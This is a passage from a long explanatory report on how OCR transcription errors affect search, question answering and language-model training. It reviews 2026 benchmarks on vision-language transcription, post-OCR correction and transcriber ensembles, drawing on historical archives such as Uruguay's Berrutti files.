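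Using a larger model helped more with formatting errors than with misread text. Moving from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to the 72-billion version raised the share of questions answered correctly despite OCR damage to the evidence by 9.4 percentage points under formatting noise, but by only 3.5 points under semantic noise. This fits the redundancy argument, because changed markup leaves the information in place, while a misread figure often removes it.

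Table format also affected the results. Markdown separates cells with vertical bars, while HTML marks every row and cell with tags. Tables in HTML were harder to retrieve than the same tables in Markdown or in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Once the model had the right table, however, Markdown gave the worst answers because it cannot represent merged cells. Retrieval had the larger effect overall. The best combination used Markdown with an embedding search and the larger Qwen2 model, and HTML did comparatively badly. A budget table with a heading that spans several columns may still be better stored in HTML, and an archive could index tables in one format and give them to the model in another.

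The answering models in all of these results were two sizes of Qwen2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. Their scores are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The pattern of losses is more likely to hold for newer models, at least where OCR has removed the information altogether.

### When an accurate transcript gives a wrong answer

InduOCRBench, a newer benchmark that Sun and colleagues published in May 2026, used a stronger model, GPT-5, to answer questions about 11 difficult types of document. They chose these types from a sample of 10,000 business documents because the layouts caused a disproportionate share of failures, so the averages describe hard cases rather than an ordinary collection of business documents.

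The contract with the struck-out deadline also had a struck-out penalty of $5,000 for each day of delay, next to the valid penalty of $2,000. The OCR software copied every figure correctly but left out the strikethrough lines. The cancelled terms therefore looked valid in the output, and the missing lines did not raise the character error rate (CER).

For nine of the types, the average scores across OCR systems were as follows:

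| Document type | OCR score (%) | Answer score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Meaning carried by colour, underlining or strike-outs | 82.9 | 52.8 |
| Watermarks | 80.5 | 90.2 |
| Very high resolution | 78.8 | 85.2 |
| Complex backgrounds | 77.4 | 88.7 |
| Historical books | 42.8 | 50.2 |
| Tables across pages | 40.7 | 63.8 |
| Very wide pages | 28.1 | 49.1 |
| Very long pages | 23.6 | 42.6 |

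The types fall in nearly the same order in both columns, except for visually styled documents, whose ranks differ widely. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, is 0.78 for all nine types and 0.95 without that one. These results suggest that the OCR score predicts quite well which documents will lead to wrong answers, unless some of a document's meaning is in its appearance.

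In every other row, the answers scored higher than the OCR because GPT-5 could infer some of the damaged content. The largest gain, 23.1 points, came on tables that OCR had split between pages, but the answers still scored only 63.8%, a poor result for anyone who relies on a budget table.

The choice of OCR system mattered greatly for some types of document. On historical books, GPT-5's answers ranged from 8.6% correct with text from GPT-4o to 83.5% with text from Hunyuan-OCR, a model built for transcription. An archive with such books would clearly benefit from better OCR software, whatever measure it used to choose it.

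Sun and colleagues also looked at where the failures happened by comparing text from PaddleOCR-VL, another specialised model, with correct text. On very wide pages, evidence retrieval and answer accuracy both fell by about 22 points. On visually styled documents, retrieval fell by only 10.6 points, but accuracy fell by 41.2. The right passage usually reached GPT-5, but without the underlining or strike-outs that the question depended on.

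The questions for this category account for part of that gap. GPT-5 generated the questions for most document types, but people wrote the ones for visually styled documents and deliberately referred to features such as underlined text and red annotations. A model can't answer a question about what is underlined from plain text. The 52.8% score therefore shows how badly OCR preserves styling, not that half of all questions about such documents would fail.

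#### Two baselines

The accuracy lost with OCR text depends on how well GPT-5 does with correct text, for which the paper gives two figures. One passage reports 100% accuracy on every type of document. Another reports an average of 89.76%, compared with 73.54% for OCR text. The lower baseline is probably right, because the paper's stated average gap of 16.22 points is the difference between 89.76% and 73.54%. A baseline of 100% would make the gap 26.5 points, which would include mistakes that GPT-5 also makes with a perfect transcript.

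The same problem affects the visually styled documents. GPT-5 apparently scored 40.3% on them with text from PaddleOCR-VL, 41.2 points below its score with correct text. Its correct-text score was therefore about 81.5%, so it still got nearly a fifth of these questions wrong when the markup recorded every underline and strike-out.

### How far better text improves search

An archive with poor search results could improve its transcription or its search engine. Asenov and colleagues got gains from better text alone, but the causes differed by language. In Arabic, Japanese and Vietnamese, the choice of OCR software explained most of the variation. In Czech, Slovenian and Croatian, once the transcript was reasonable, most of the gain came from reducing inflected words to their dictionary forms. A Czech noun has many forms, and a keyword search treats each as a separate word even if the OCR is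 perfect.

A single processing step of this kind could change the share of successful searches by more than 10 percentage points with the OCR unchanged. Better text also helped embedding search, particularly on pages full of figures. Asenov and colleagues chose the settings for each language by their accuracy on the benchmark, which probably overstates the gains a little. They tested only the search and did not have a model answer questions from the pages.

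*Reading Beyond OCR Noise* (Deshpande, Mondal and colleagues, 2026) found that, beyond a certain point, better transcription hardly improved search. The study used about 200,000 pages from the public archive of the legislative assembly of the Indian state of Punjab, dating from the 1950s to 2024. The pages are in Punjabi, Hindi and English, often mixed on one page, and many of the older ones have faded type and ink showing through from the other side.

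The researchers transcribed 20 pages by hand to measure accuracy. Google's Gemini 3.1 got 99.7% of the characters right. The researchers' own locally run software got 95.67% right, making about 14 times as many errors. They then ran 200 questions through an embedding search on the text from each system. The right page was among the first five results for 192 questions with Gemini's text and 191 with the local software's text.

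This strongly supports the redundancy argument, but the accuracy figures need some caution. Gemini's reported word accuracy was only 89.6%. Every wrong word has at least one wrong character or space, so with words of ordinary length, errors in 0.3% of characters could hardly spoil a tenth of the words. The real difference in character accuracy may be smaller than reported. The sample is also small, with 20 pages from an archive that covers seven decades.

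Finding the page did not guarantee a good answer. Answer F1 was about 0.18 when the system searched once. It rose to about 0.35 when a language model could check the top result, rewrite the question and search again, up to three times in all. F1 penalises a correct answer for being wordier than the reference, so these low scores partly reflect style. Deshpande and colleagues did not compare answers produced from different OCR text, so their results don't show whether Gemini's transcripts would have improved the answers.

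The same study shows how much accuracy depends on layout analysis. Replacing a general text detector with a layout model trained for the task, while keeping the same character recognition software, raised character accuracy from 89.00% to 95.67% and word accuracy from about 60% to 80%.

### Answering from a damaged passage

*MultiOCR-QA* isolates the answering step by giving the model the right paragraph directly. It contains about 60,000 questions on historical text in English, French and German. Six models answered each question twice, once from raw OCR and once from corrected text. One of the measures was whether the answer contained the correct string exactly:

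| Language | Average CER | Relative fall in answers containing the correct string |
|---|---|---|
| French | 5.2% | 19–22% |
| English | 9.9% | 8–15% |
| German | 28.2% | 59–66% |

The French text had about half the error rate of the English text, yet French answers lost more accuracy, so character accuracy did not predict even which language would do worse. French answers were longer, averaging 3.1 words against 2.1, which gives an error more chances to prevent an exact match. The sources also differed. Most of the English questions used American newspapers that GPT-3.5 had corrected, so the "correct" English version may itself contain mistakes.

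The German result is weak evidence, despite looking dramatic. The supposedly corrected German text was itself full of errors, so native speakers who rated a sample of the questions gave the German answers an average of 1.6 out of 5 for correctness.

The measured damage also depends on the metric. BERTScore, which uses embeddings to compare the meaning of two texts, fell by at most about 5% in English and 2% in French. Such a score changes little when one digit of a date is wrong, but a historian would count that answer as a failure.

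The study also tested whether a language model could repair the text first, using 513 English questions with reliable hand-made corrections. After Gemma 2 corrected the OCR, the share of its answers that exactly matched the right one rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, compared with 16.8% when it used correct text. But the share that contained the right string anywhere fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. Repair seems to have made the answers tidier but lost some of the facts. Correcting the finished answer instead made all three measures worse, presumably because the model could no longer see the passage.

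Redundancy is lowest in forms and receipts, where nearly every character matters and a misread price can't be reconstructed from the surrounding sentence. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested how well language models extract named fields from such documents. On a set of receipts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.87 with correct text, but 0.49 with OCR text from PaddleOCR, 0.28 with EasyOCR and 0.15 with Tesseract. In 10 of 27 comparisons, the best model on OCR text was different from the best model on correct text. An institution that wants to extract sums from old ledgers should therefore test models on its own OCR output.

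### Counting errors by the damage they do

CER counts all errors equally, and one possible remedy is to weight each error individually. *Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) starts with two English lines with one error each. In the first, "strategically" has become "strategicallv", which any reader can fix. In the second, the agency acronym AGFD has become ACFD, which looks just as plausible but names a different organisation.

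Their measure, semCER, finds the same character changes as CER but charges each a severity between 0 and 1:

$$\text{semCER} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{q} s_i$$

Here m is the number of characters in the correct text, q is the number of changes and $s_i$ is the severity of change i. If every severity is 1, the result is the ordinary CER. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compares the correct line with the OCR line and rates the severity of each change. A cosmetic change scores 0, and an error that reads perfectly but is false scores 1. In the memo's "De pot 11", the 11 should get a much higher score than the stray space.

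Nguyen and Zang compared these ratings with those of human readers in English, Vietnamese and Chinese. When they sorted a set of errors by severity, the top tenth contained 81–92% of the damage that people would have caught by checking the tenth they considered worst. Sorting by each error's contribution to CER caught only 29–55%. An archive that can check only a few corrections would therefore catch much more of the damage by sorting by severity. But computing semCER requires a correct transcript, so the method suits a hand-checked sample that shows which kinds of error a given program makes.

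CER did better than semCER at grading whole transcripts. After the researchers removed differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, its correlation with readers' ratings in English was 0.93, compared with 0.89 for semCER. An archive can therefore use CER to judge which transcript is better overall, but not to identify which mistakes are dangerous. The readers were judging how easily they could notice and repair an error, and nobody has yet shown that semCER predicts the accuracy of an AI system's answers. Neither measure would detect the missing line through £48,000, since both begin by comparing characters.

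The survey *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends a broader check, in which software verifies a transcript's content, completeness and structure against the page image. This would cover omissions, scrambled tables, and fluent text that vision-language models produce but that isn't on the page.

### Which models the results cover

The newest software in these experiments did the transcribing, not the answering:

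| Study | Software that produced the text | Models that answered |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Six systems, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Qwen2, Llama 3.1 |
| *MultiOCR-QA* | Existing OCR of historical collections | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2, Mixtral |
| Sun and colleagues | Ten systems, including Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
| Asenov and colleagues | Four systems, including Mistral OCR 3 | None (search only) |
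| Deshpande and colleagues | Gemini 3.1, Surya2, Sarvam and their own | Open-weight models run locally |

*Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* also used 2026 models, including Gemini 3.1 and Qwen3.7, but to correct OCR text. None of these studies tested a late-2026 model on the same questions with both clean and damaged text, so how much answer accuracy current systems lose is unknown. Stronger models will probably reconstruct more damaged words from context. They may also more often report that a clause has two deadlines instead of choosing one. But if nothing nearby contradicts a misreading like ACFD, even a very good model has no evidence of the error.

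A model that could look at the page again would avoid this limit. Sun and colleagues tried a simple version of this by giving GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of their text. Average accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%, but accuracy on the visually styled documents rose from 40.3% to 51.6% because the strike-outs and colours were visible again. The obvious next experiment is to give the model both the transcript and an enlarged image of the lines it relies on, which should be feasible in any system that stores each passage's position on the scan.

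## Whether vision-language models remove transcription errors or hide them

Vision-language models remove many transcription errors, and on most pages of old typescript the better ones misread far fewer characters than traditional OCR does. But some of their remaining errors are real words and names that were never on the page, and a reader who has only the transcript can't detect them. Several research groups measured such errors in 2026, and the results differ sharply from one model to the next.

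### How expectation can overrule the page

A vision-language model's transcript is a compromise between the marks on the page and the words that the model expects. Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture of that compromise. For two possible readings of a word, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{image})}{P(B \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{image} \mid A)}{P(\text{image} \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

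The first ratio on the right is how much better the marks on the page fit A than B. The second is how much more likely A was than B before the marks were considered. Suppose that, for the surname on the invented 1974 memo, Burnett was 20 times as likely as Burnell before the marks were considered. On a clean scan, the marks might fit Burnell 1,000 times better, which makes Burnell 50 times as likely overall. On speckled microfilm, they might fit Burnell only 4 times better, which leaves Burnett 5 times as likely. The model then writes "Burnett", and the transcript doesn't show that the decision was close.

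The same arithmetic explains why these models read damaged text so well, since the expected word is usually the right one. They are more likely to make mistakes on unusual text, such as a rare surname, a period spelling or a clerk's typing error.

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* examined how one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, "corrects" words. The researchers highlighted one word on each page, scrambled its inner letters and asked the model to read it. In at least some of its layers, the model gave the altered word more weight than the original, so it had not simply missed the change. Whether it restored the normal spelling depended on how far the scrambling had shifted its internal representation of the word. Of the 20 words it restored, 19 were in the quarter where that representation had shifted least. It restored 8–10% of words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. It never restored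 a word whose letters the researchers had replaced at random, presumably because no familiar word was close enough. Sometimes it instead copied a prominent word from elsewhere on the page, reading "Leonardo" as "innovation" in an article about disruptive innovation.

### The Uruguayan microfilm

Uruguay's Berrutti Archive holds files from the country's dictatorship, and human rights investigators need to know exactly whom the files name. The archive's poor microfilm scans are a demanding test of these models. In July 2026 Gardella and colleagues ran 17 systems on 175 of its pages. The open model Qwen 3.6 had the lowest median character error rate (CER), 1.72%, in reasoning mode, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Tesseract, a widely used traditional program, had a median CER of 11.86%.

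However, Qwen's mean error rate was 11.17%, more than six times its median of 1.72%, so some pages must have failed badly. If nine pages in ten had the median rate, the tenth would need a rate of about 96% to produce that mean. DocTR, a traditional program, had a slightly lower mean than Qwen, at 10.23%, but a higher median, at 5.74%.

The researchers then read the transcripts and found four recurring kinds of failure. One of them, incomplete transcription, probably explains many of the worst scores. A model may skip the top, middle or bottom of a page, or start correctly and then get stuck repeating text, often where the typist had filled a line with dots. These failures show up clearly in the CER.

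In orthographic normalization, the model unpredictably corrects spelling, punctuation or capitalization. Qwen 3.6 corrected the typist's "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone, so a historian can't tell from the transcript whether a correct spelling was the typist's or the model's. Surya, a model built for OCR, preserved more of the original spelling but tended to transcribe unclear Spanish words as English ones.

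Spurious additions are words with no counterpart on the page. Where a model accepted written instructions, the researchers told it to mark unreadable text as illegible and not to invent any. On a patch with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models wrote plausible words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which is good evidence that they were predicting the words rather than reading faint traces of type. Models also added names to lists of people, even where the type was clear.

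In a semantic substitution, the model replaces the name of one person or country with that of another, and the sentence still reads well. The printed text was legible in most of the examples, so poor scanning can't fully explain these errors.

Character error rate (CER) barely rises when a transcript gives the wrong name. Changing "Mr Burnell" to "Mr Hartley" takes six single-character edits, which is an error rate of 0.3% on a page of 2,000 characters. If software instead dropped 40 accents from that page, the error rate would be 2%, nearly seven times higher, even though the transcript would still name the right man.

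Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but don't count them. A follow-up in October came closer to a count. Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, marked 5,209 mentions of people, dates, places, organisations and identifiers on the same pages. They then checked whether each one appeared, exactly as typed, somewhere in the transcript. The table sets their results beside the error rates from July:

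| System | Median CER | Mean CER | All marked items preserved | Person names preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning | 1.72% | 11.17% | 68.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 2.01% | 9.19% | 85.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 3.27% | 10.06% | 59.4% | 41.1% |
| Surya | 4.00% | 8.87% | 67.2% | 53.3% |
| DocTR (traditional) | 5.74% | 10.23% | 59.0% | 53.0% |
| Tesseract (traditional) | 11.86% | 20.92% | 49.4% | 44.3% |

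Qwen 3.6 without reasoning is strong evidence for the optimistic view, because it preserved far more names than any traditional program. But an archive that chose by median CER would have picked the reasoning mode, which lost about 40% of the names. Gemma 4's median error rate was less than a third of Tesseract's, but it preserved fewer names. Pages that failed outright probably account for part of this discrepancy, since a skipped list loses every name on it, and one document has 375 marked items.

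DocTR's errors were easier to recover from. When Mariño and colleagues accepted matches with up to two wrong characters, DocTR rose from thirteenth place to fourth, because many of its mistakes involved accented vowels or the letter ñ. A fuzzy search can find a name with a missing accent, but not one that a model has replaced with another person's name.

This measure doesn't penalise invented names, so a transcript that contained every name on the page and ten others would score 100%. Both studies also left out commercial models, because the archive's privacy rules require page images to stay on local machines. Speed is also a constraint there, since Qwen 3.6 took 53.9 seconds a page and DocTR took 0.57. At those speeds, a single machine would need about five years to process the archive's three million pages with Qwen and about 20 days with DocTR.

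### Deliberate misspellings

Poor images cause both misreading and rewriting, which makes the two hard to separate in old documents. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* avoids this problem with FaithC4, a benchmark of 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. The researchers took text from the web, altered about 5% of the characters and rendered it as clean, legible pages. In some versions they scrambled the inner letters of words, so "standard" became "sdanartd". In others they replaced letters at random or with lookalikes. Models are scored against the altered text, so transcribing "sdanartd" as "standard" counts as an error.

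Scrambling raised the word error rate on English by less than 0.2 percentage points for Tesseract and DocTR, and by about two to seven points for most general-purpose vision-language models. When olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for OCR, made an error on a scrambled word, it restored the original word 58.63% of the time. The figure was 0% for Tesseract, DocTR and Google's Gemini-3-Flash.

The paper's text sometimes treats these percentages as shares of all altered words, which would make the problem look many times worse than it was. They are shares of the misread words, and olmOCR misread fewer than 5% of the scrambled words. Multiplying the two rates shows how often a scrambled word came out in its normal spelling:

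| System | Scrambled words misread | Share of those restored to normal spelling | Share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.49% | 1.65% | 0.06% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |

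olmOCR silently corrected about one scrambled word in 35, and InternVL about one in 21. Such corrections are uncommon, but an archive with millions of pages would contain many of them.

Scrambling some words on a page also caused more errors in the unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.40% of words on the original pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. Testing on clean pages does not reveal this problem. Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both misread 0.35% of words on the original pages, but on pages with scrambled words, the error rate on unaltered words rose to 0.41% for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.18% for Qwen3.5-4B.

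Like file numbers, product codes are text that a model can't predict. The paper tested how well systems extracted ten-character codes from 150 real product-compliance documents. Small vision-language models that answered directly from the page images had a median score of 68.6%. When separate OCR software transcribed the pages first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the codes, the median was 93.5%. The second setup used a much stronger model for the extraction, so the gap overstates the benefit of separate OCR. Still, the models that lost the most accuracy on random letters in FaithC4 also tended to do worst on the codes.

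### Whether newer models still do it

Gemini-3-Flash is the best evidence that rewriting is a fault of particular models and not of generative models in general. Its predecessor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, lost 0.97 points of word accuracy on scrambled English text. Gemini-3-Flash lost only 0.13, about the same as traditional OCR, and restored none of roughly 20,000 scrambled words.

Size alone doesn't seem to bring this about. In two families of Qwen models, the versions with 2 billion parameters handled altered text better than those with 4 to 30 billion. Telling two of the Qwen models that a page might contain errors, and that they must not correct any, reduced the damage by roughly 30–50%. Letting them reason first made little further difference.

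Gemini did well on FaithC4, but the alterations still raised its word error rate on Korean pages by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The benchmark also uses perfectly legible pages, so it doesn't test what a model does when it loses its place or can't see a word. *The Cognitive Gap in the Archive* tested three commercial models on Chinese newspapers from the 1940s, which have vertical columns and articles that wrap around one another. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 made up historically plausible passages when they could no longer follow the text. Doubao, the third model, recognised characters well but couldn't keep track of the layout.

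The results are much more encouraging for English handwriting. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* reports a test of Gemini 3 Pro on 10,000 words of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century records. The character error rate was 1.67%, or 0.69% without counting capitals and punctuation, which works out at four or five errors a page. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* puts the specialised platform Transkribus at 8% without training on the collection and about 3% with it. A person could easily correct four or five errors a page, but the transcript doesn't show where they are.

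A model could leave a blank when it cannot read the writing, and some recent ones occasionally do. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (November 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 declined to transcribe 5 of 2,465 images, explaining each time that the writing was too hard to read. The researchers checked the five images and agreed that they were unusually difficult. But Claude's character error rate over the whole set was about 27%, so it must have guessed wrongly on many of the images it did transcribe. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a lower error rate, about 17%, and never declined. The study also describes a failure it calls "confident hallucination", in which the model outputs Urdu unrelated to the handwriting.

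*Hawkeye* (2026), a study of nearly illegible text, found that on video frames with the smallest lettering, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time and the newer GPT-6 Astra 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra may be reading frames that GPT-5 could not, or it may be guessing more often, and the rate of blanks doesn't show which. FaithC4 has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5, so it is unclear whether they copy odd spellings as faithfully as Gemini-3-Flash.

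### Ancient Greek and Arabic print

Most of this evidence comes from widely used modern languages. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five open vision-language models with two traditional programs, Kraken and Tesseract, on printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic. The type of system did not predict its accuracy. Kraken, which had versions trained on the same kinds of edition, had the lowest median character error rate in Arabic, at 3.1%, compared with 10.5% for the best vision-language model. In Greek, Kraken tied with the vision-language model LightOnOCR at 4.1%. Tesseract, without that specialised training, had the highest error rate in Arabic, at 24.6%, and did worse than most of the vision-language models in Greek.

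The researchers also rendered pages with altered text. Changing the word order had little effect on any system. Changing the characters raised the median CER by 11 to 42 points for the vision-language models, but by only 3 to 6 for the traditional programs. This fits the idea that the models repair strange words, although they may just find unfamiliar strings harder to read.

The researchers measured how much the image contributed to each piece of a model's Greek output by comparing that piece's probability with and without the image. When olmOCR replaced a word with a different real word, the image contributed less than it did to ordinary misreadings, as expected if the model was guessing. When Qwen3-VL-8B made the same kind of error, the image contributed more than it did to ordinary misreadings, so a fluent wrong word does not always mean that the model made little use of the image.

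Fixes that worked in one language often failed in the other. One method that strengthens the influence of the image lowered the error rates of two Qwen models in Greek but raised them in Arabic. Restricting the same models to the Greek script raised their median character error rate by more than 60 points. An archive with an unusual script can't safely reuse settings from someone else's tests, and it may do better with a small recogniser trained on its own pages.

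### Omissions in the Havana prison registers

In *The Machine's Silences*, Sanjurjo (2026), a historian who has worked with an AI model for a year, describes using it to transcribe twelve volumes of nineteenth-century registers from the royal prison in Havana. The model reads the notarial handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. Its characteristic error is to leave something out, such as a marginal note, a second offence or the brief line that records a prisoner's death. Such omissions get less attention than invented text.

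This is one practitioner's observation, and he gives no error counts. But it fits the incomplete transcriptions in the Berrutti study, and his explanation of why omissions are dangerous is convincing. Anyone who checks a transcript against the page will notice an invented detail because they won't find it there, but a missing line gives them nothing to look for.

Sanjurjo's project takes two blind readings of each page and records a level of confidence for every field. It stores what someone read on the page separately from what they inferred from context, along with the evidence for each inference. The team also found a pull towards the expected in longer texts. When they asked models to draft prisoners' biographies, the drafts kept turning into stories of hardship and redemption, regardless of the instructions.

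### Correcting the text afterwards

A language model that corrects existing OCR text usually works without the page image, using only the text and the patterns it learned in training. Given "Bumell", it has to choose between Burnell, Bunnell and other names. A wrong choice also removes the odd spelling that might have made a reader suspicious.

The best results come from large recent models working on poor text. In the Swiss newspaper tests in *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems*, Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the character error rate of transcripts from five OCR programs by an average of 44.5%. The error rate of the worst transcript, EasyOCR's, fell from 10.88% to 3.41%. GPT-4o reduced the error rate by only 14.4% on average and made the two cleanest transcripts slightly worse. Qwen3 32B raised it by 2.4% on average.

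Smaller models can do much more damage than that. Gómez Rey and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to correct transcripts from five extraction tools, and overall accuracy fell for all five. Marker, the best of the tools, fell from 98.70% of characters correct to 82.82% overall, and from 99.56% to 51.66% on clean scans. They had instructed the model to keep the content exactly as it was and to change nothing in proper names except accents. A few misjudged spellings couldn't cause a loss that large, so the model probably dropped or rewrote whole passages.

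The effect of text-only correction also depends on the language. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that it significantly improved the output of four of seven systems in Greek but made the output of six of seven worse in Arabic. The largest improvement in Greek was 0.90 points, for Tesseract.

An OCR corrector can lower the average error rate while introducing errors into text that was correct. Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026), in *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, therefore counted new errors separately. They worked on confidential engineering reports that mix the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, and OCR often confuses letters that look identical in the two. Nobody outside the organisation would recheck the output, so the researchers agreed with the documents' owner that a corrector could add no more than 100 errors to 5,204 test lines.

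| Corrector | CER | New errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.34% | 1,132 |
| Byte-level model, without the edit limit or training on reports | 4.91% | 286 |
| Byte-level model, with both | 3.69% | 84 |

Qwen looks like a modest improvement if judged by CER alone. Many of its new errors came from "correcting" technical codes such as KMK 2.01.03-19, which it treated as misspelled words. The byte-level model handles text in units smaller than words, and the researchers trained it on errors like those in their own scans. The edit limit discards any correction that would change more than three characters in a line.

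A rule like this would stop a corrector from turning Burnell into Hartley, which takes six edits, but not from turning Burnell into Burnett or RW/112 into RW/172. An archive that uses correction should therefore keep the original OCR text beside the corrected version, so that a search can cover both and a reader can see what the model changed.

### Comparing several transcribers

Two transcribers that make different mistakes can expose each other's errors. If they disagree about a word, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can look at the page. Suppose that each misreads 5% of names, that their errors are independent, and that when both misread a name, they choose the same wrong reading one time in five. The chance that they agree on a wrong name is then

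$$0.05 \times 0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.0005$$

or one name in 2,000. A person would have to check about one name in ten.

*Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) compared three recognisers on images of 753 words in Manchu, a language with few digital resources. At least one recogniser misread 73 of the words, and for 67 of these the three outputs did not all match. Checking only those 67 words, about 9% of the total, would leave six errors, compared with 28 for the best single configuration.

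Software can also choose between the readings. *LV-ROVER-MLT* (2026) combined five readings of Maltese text and restored missing accents, which gave a CER of 1.22%, compared with 1.43% for the best single reading. The gain is smaller than in the Manchu example because no person looked at the disputed words.

A much larger test, on the 1912 and 1921 editions of a US physician directory, found similarly modest gains. Each edition has about 140,000 to 150,000 entries under town headings, so one misread heading can put a whole list of doctors in the wrong place. *The American Medical Directory Panel* (Dahl, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked several automatic methods against a version that people had typed in twice. A program written with AI coding agents, which applied fixed rules to commercial OCR text, recovered about 97% of the hand-typed records. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had both the page images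 and the OCR text, recovered about 94%. The two methods failed on partly different records, and combining them raised the figure to about 98%.

Dahl and colleagues deliberately call this agreement rather than accuracy. The typists made an unknown number of mistakes, and nobody can count the entries that both the typists and the software missed. Three of the methods also started from the same OCR text. If that text has "Bumell" for "Burnell", all three may repeat the error, so their agreement is weak evidence of what is on the page.

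In the example with names, suppose that half of each transcriber's errors come from a shared source and match exactly. The transcribers would then agree on a wrong name 2.5% of the time, about 50 times as often as with independent errors. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system with this risk, which selects training data by comparing transcripts from models with different designs. The system accepts passages on which the models largely agree and sends some of the unresolved cases to people. The report acknowledges that the models can still share an error.

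Comparing different models' transcripts should work well for catching invented text, since the models in the Berrutti study filled the same unreadable patch with different words, but poorly for catching silent spelling correction, because every model that repairs "sdanartd" will write "standard". Pairing a vision-language model with traditional OCR would help with spelling correction. Gardella and colleagues suggest combining systems for a similar reason, though they haven't tested it. The pair might also catch some omissions, since software could flag any region that layout analysis found but that is missing from the model's transcript. A marginal note that both systems skipped would still go unnoticed.

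## What transcription errors do to models trained on the text

Correcting scanned text after a model has trained on it doesn't remove the errors from the model. Garbled text wastes some training computation. An error that reads like ordinary language can teach the model a false fact or a meaningless phrase. A wrong date or label can do harm even when the transcript is perfect, because the model learns from the document as if it were something else.

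Some experiments have found noisy training text very damaging and others almost harmless, mostly because they used different kinds of noise and measured different kinds of harm.

### How much training bad OCR wastes

The best measurement of wasted training comes from talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model trained only on English text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) explain in *Introducing talkie* that such a model can help researchers study how well AI predicts events or arrives at inventions it has never read about. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all 260 billion of its training tokens were transcribed from paper sources such as books, newspapers, patents and court decisions.

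Levine and colleagues measured the effect of poor transcription by training models on different transcriptions of the same texts, with the same amount of computation for each. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on raw text from conventional OCR had 30% of the "learning efficiency" of a model trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning with regular expressions, which are search patterns that can be used to remove recurring junk, raised this to 68%.

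Learning efficiency here means the share of the human-transcription model's performance that another model reaches with equal computation. The announcement gives no formula, but the figure probably compares improvements over some baseline, such as guessing. On a test with four choices per question, guessing scores 25%. If the model trained on human transcriptions scored 45%, the raw-OCR model would score 31% and the model trained on cleaned text about 39%. A ratio of raw test scores is very unlikely, because 30% of 45% is 13.5%, far worse than guessing. At 30% efficiency, the raw-OCR model could need much more than 3.3 times the computation to catch up, because extra training usually brings smaller and smaller gains.

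The result also depends on how bad the OCR was. The announcement gives no character error rate, but its sample page from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is badly garbled, with phrases such as "a l^^ely e^merald ^reen". An archive whose transcripts have a 2% error rate should expect to lose much less.

Text like the *Oz* sample probably wastes computation in two ways. A model normally handles "emerald" as one or two tokens, but "e^merald" takes more, so the model processes fewer words for the same computation. Training also adjusts the parameters to predict each stray mark, though the model can learn little from it. This may be why crude cleaning recovered so much, since deleting a stray mark, unlike restoring a missing letter, doesn't require knowing the original text.

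Levine and colleagues also compared talkie with a model of the same design, trained with the same amount of computation on modern web pages. The modern model did better on standard tests, but about half of its lead disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. They suspect that poor OCR and differences in subject matter explain the rest. The comparison can't isolate the effect of OCR because the training texts also cover different subjects.

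Researchers had seen signs of the problem before. Todorov and Colavizza, in *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models* (2022), trained pairs of identical models from scratch, one on OCR text and one on the corrected version. For each word that both models knew, they listed the words that each model placed closest to it, and calculated how far the two lists overlapped:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{words on both lists}}{\text{length of each list}}$$

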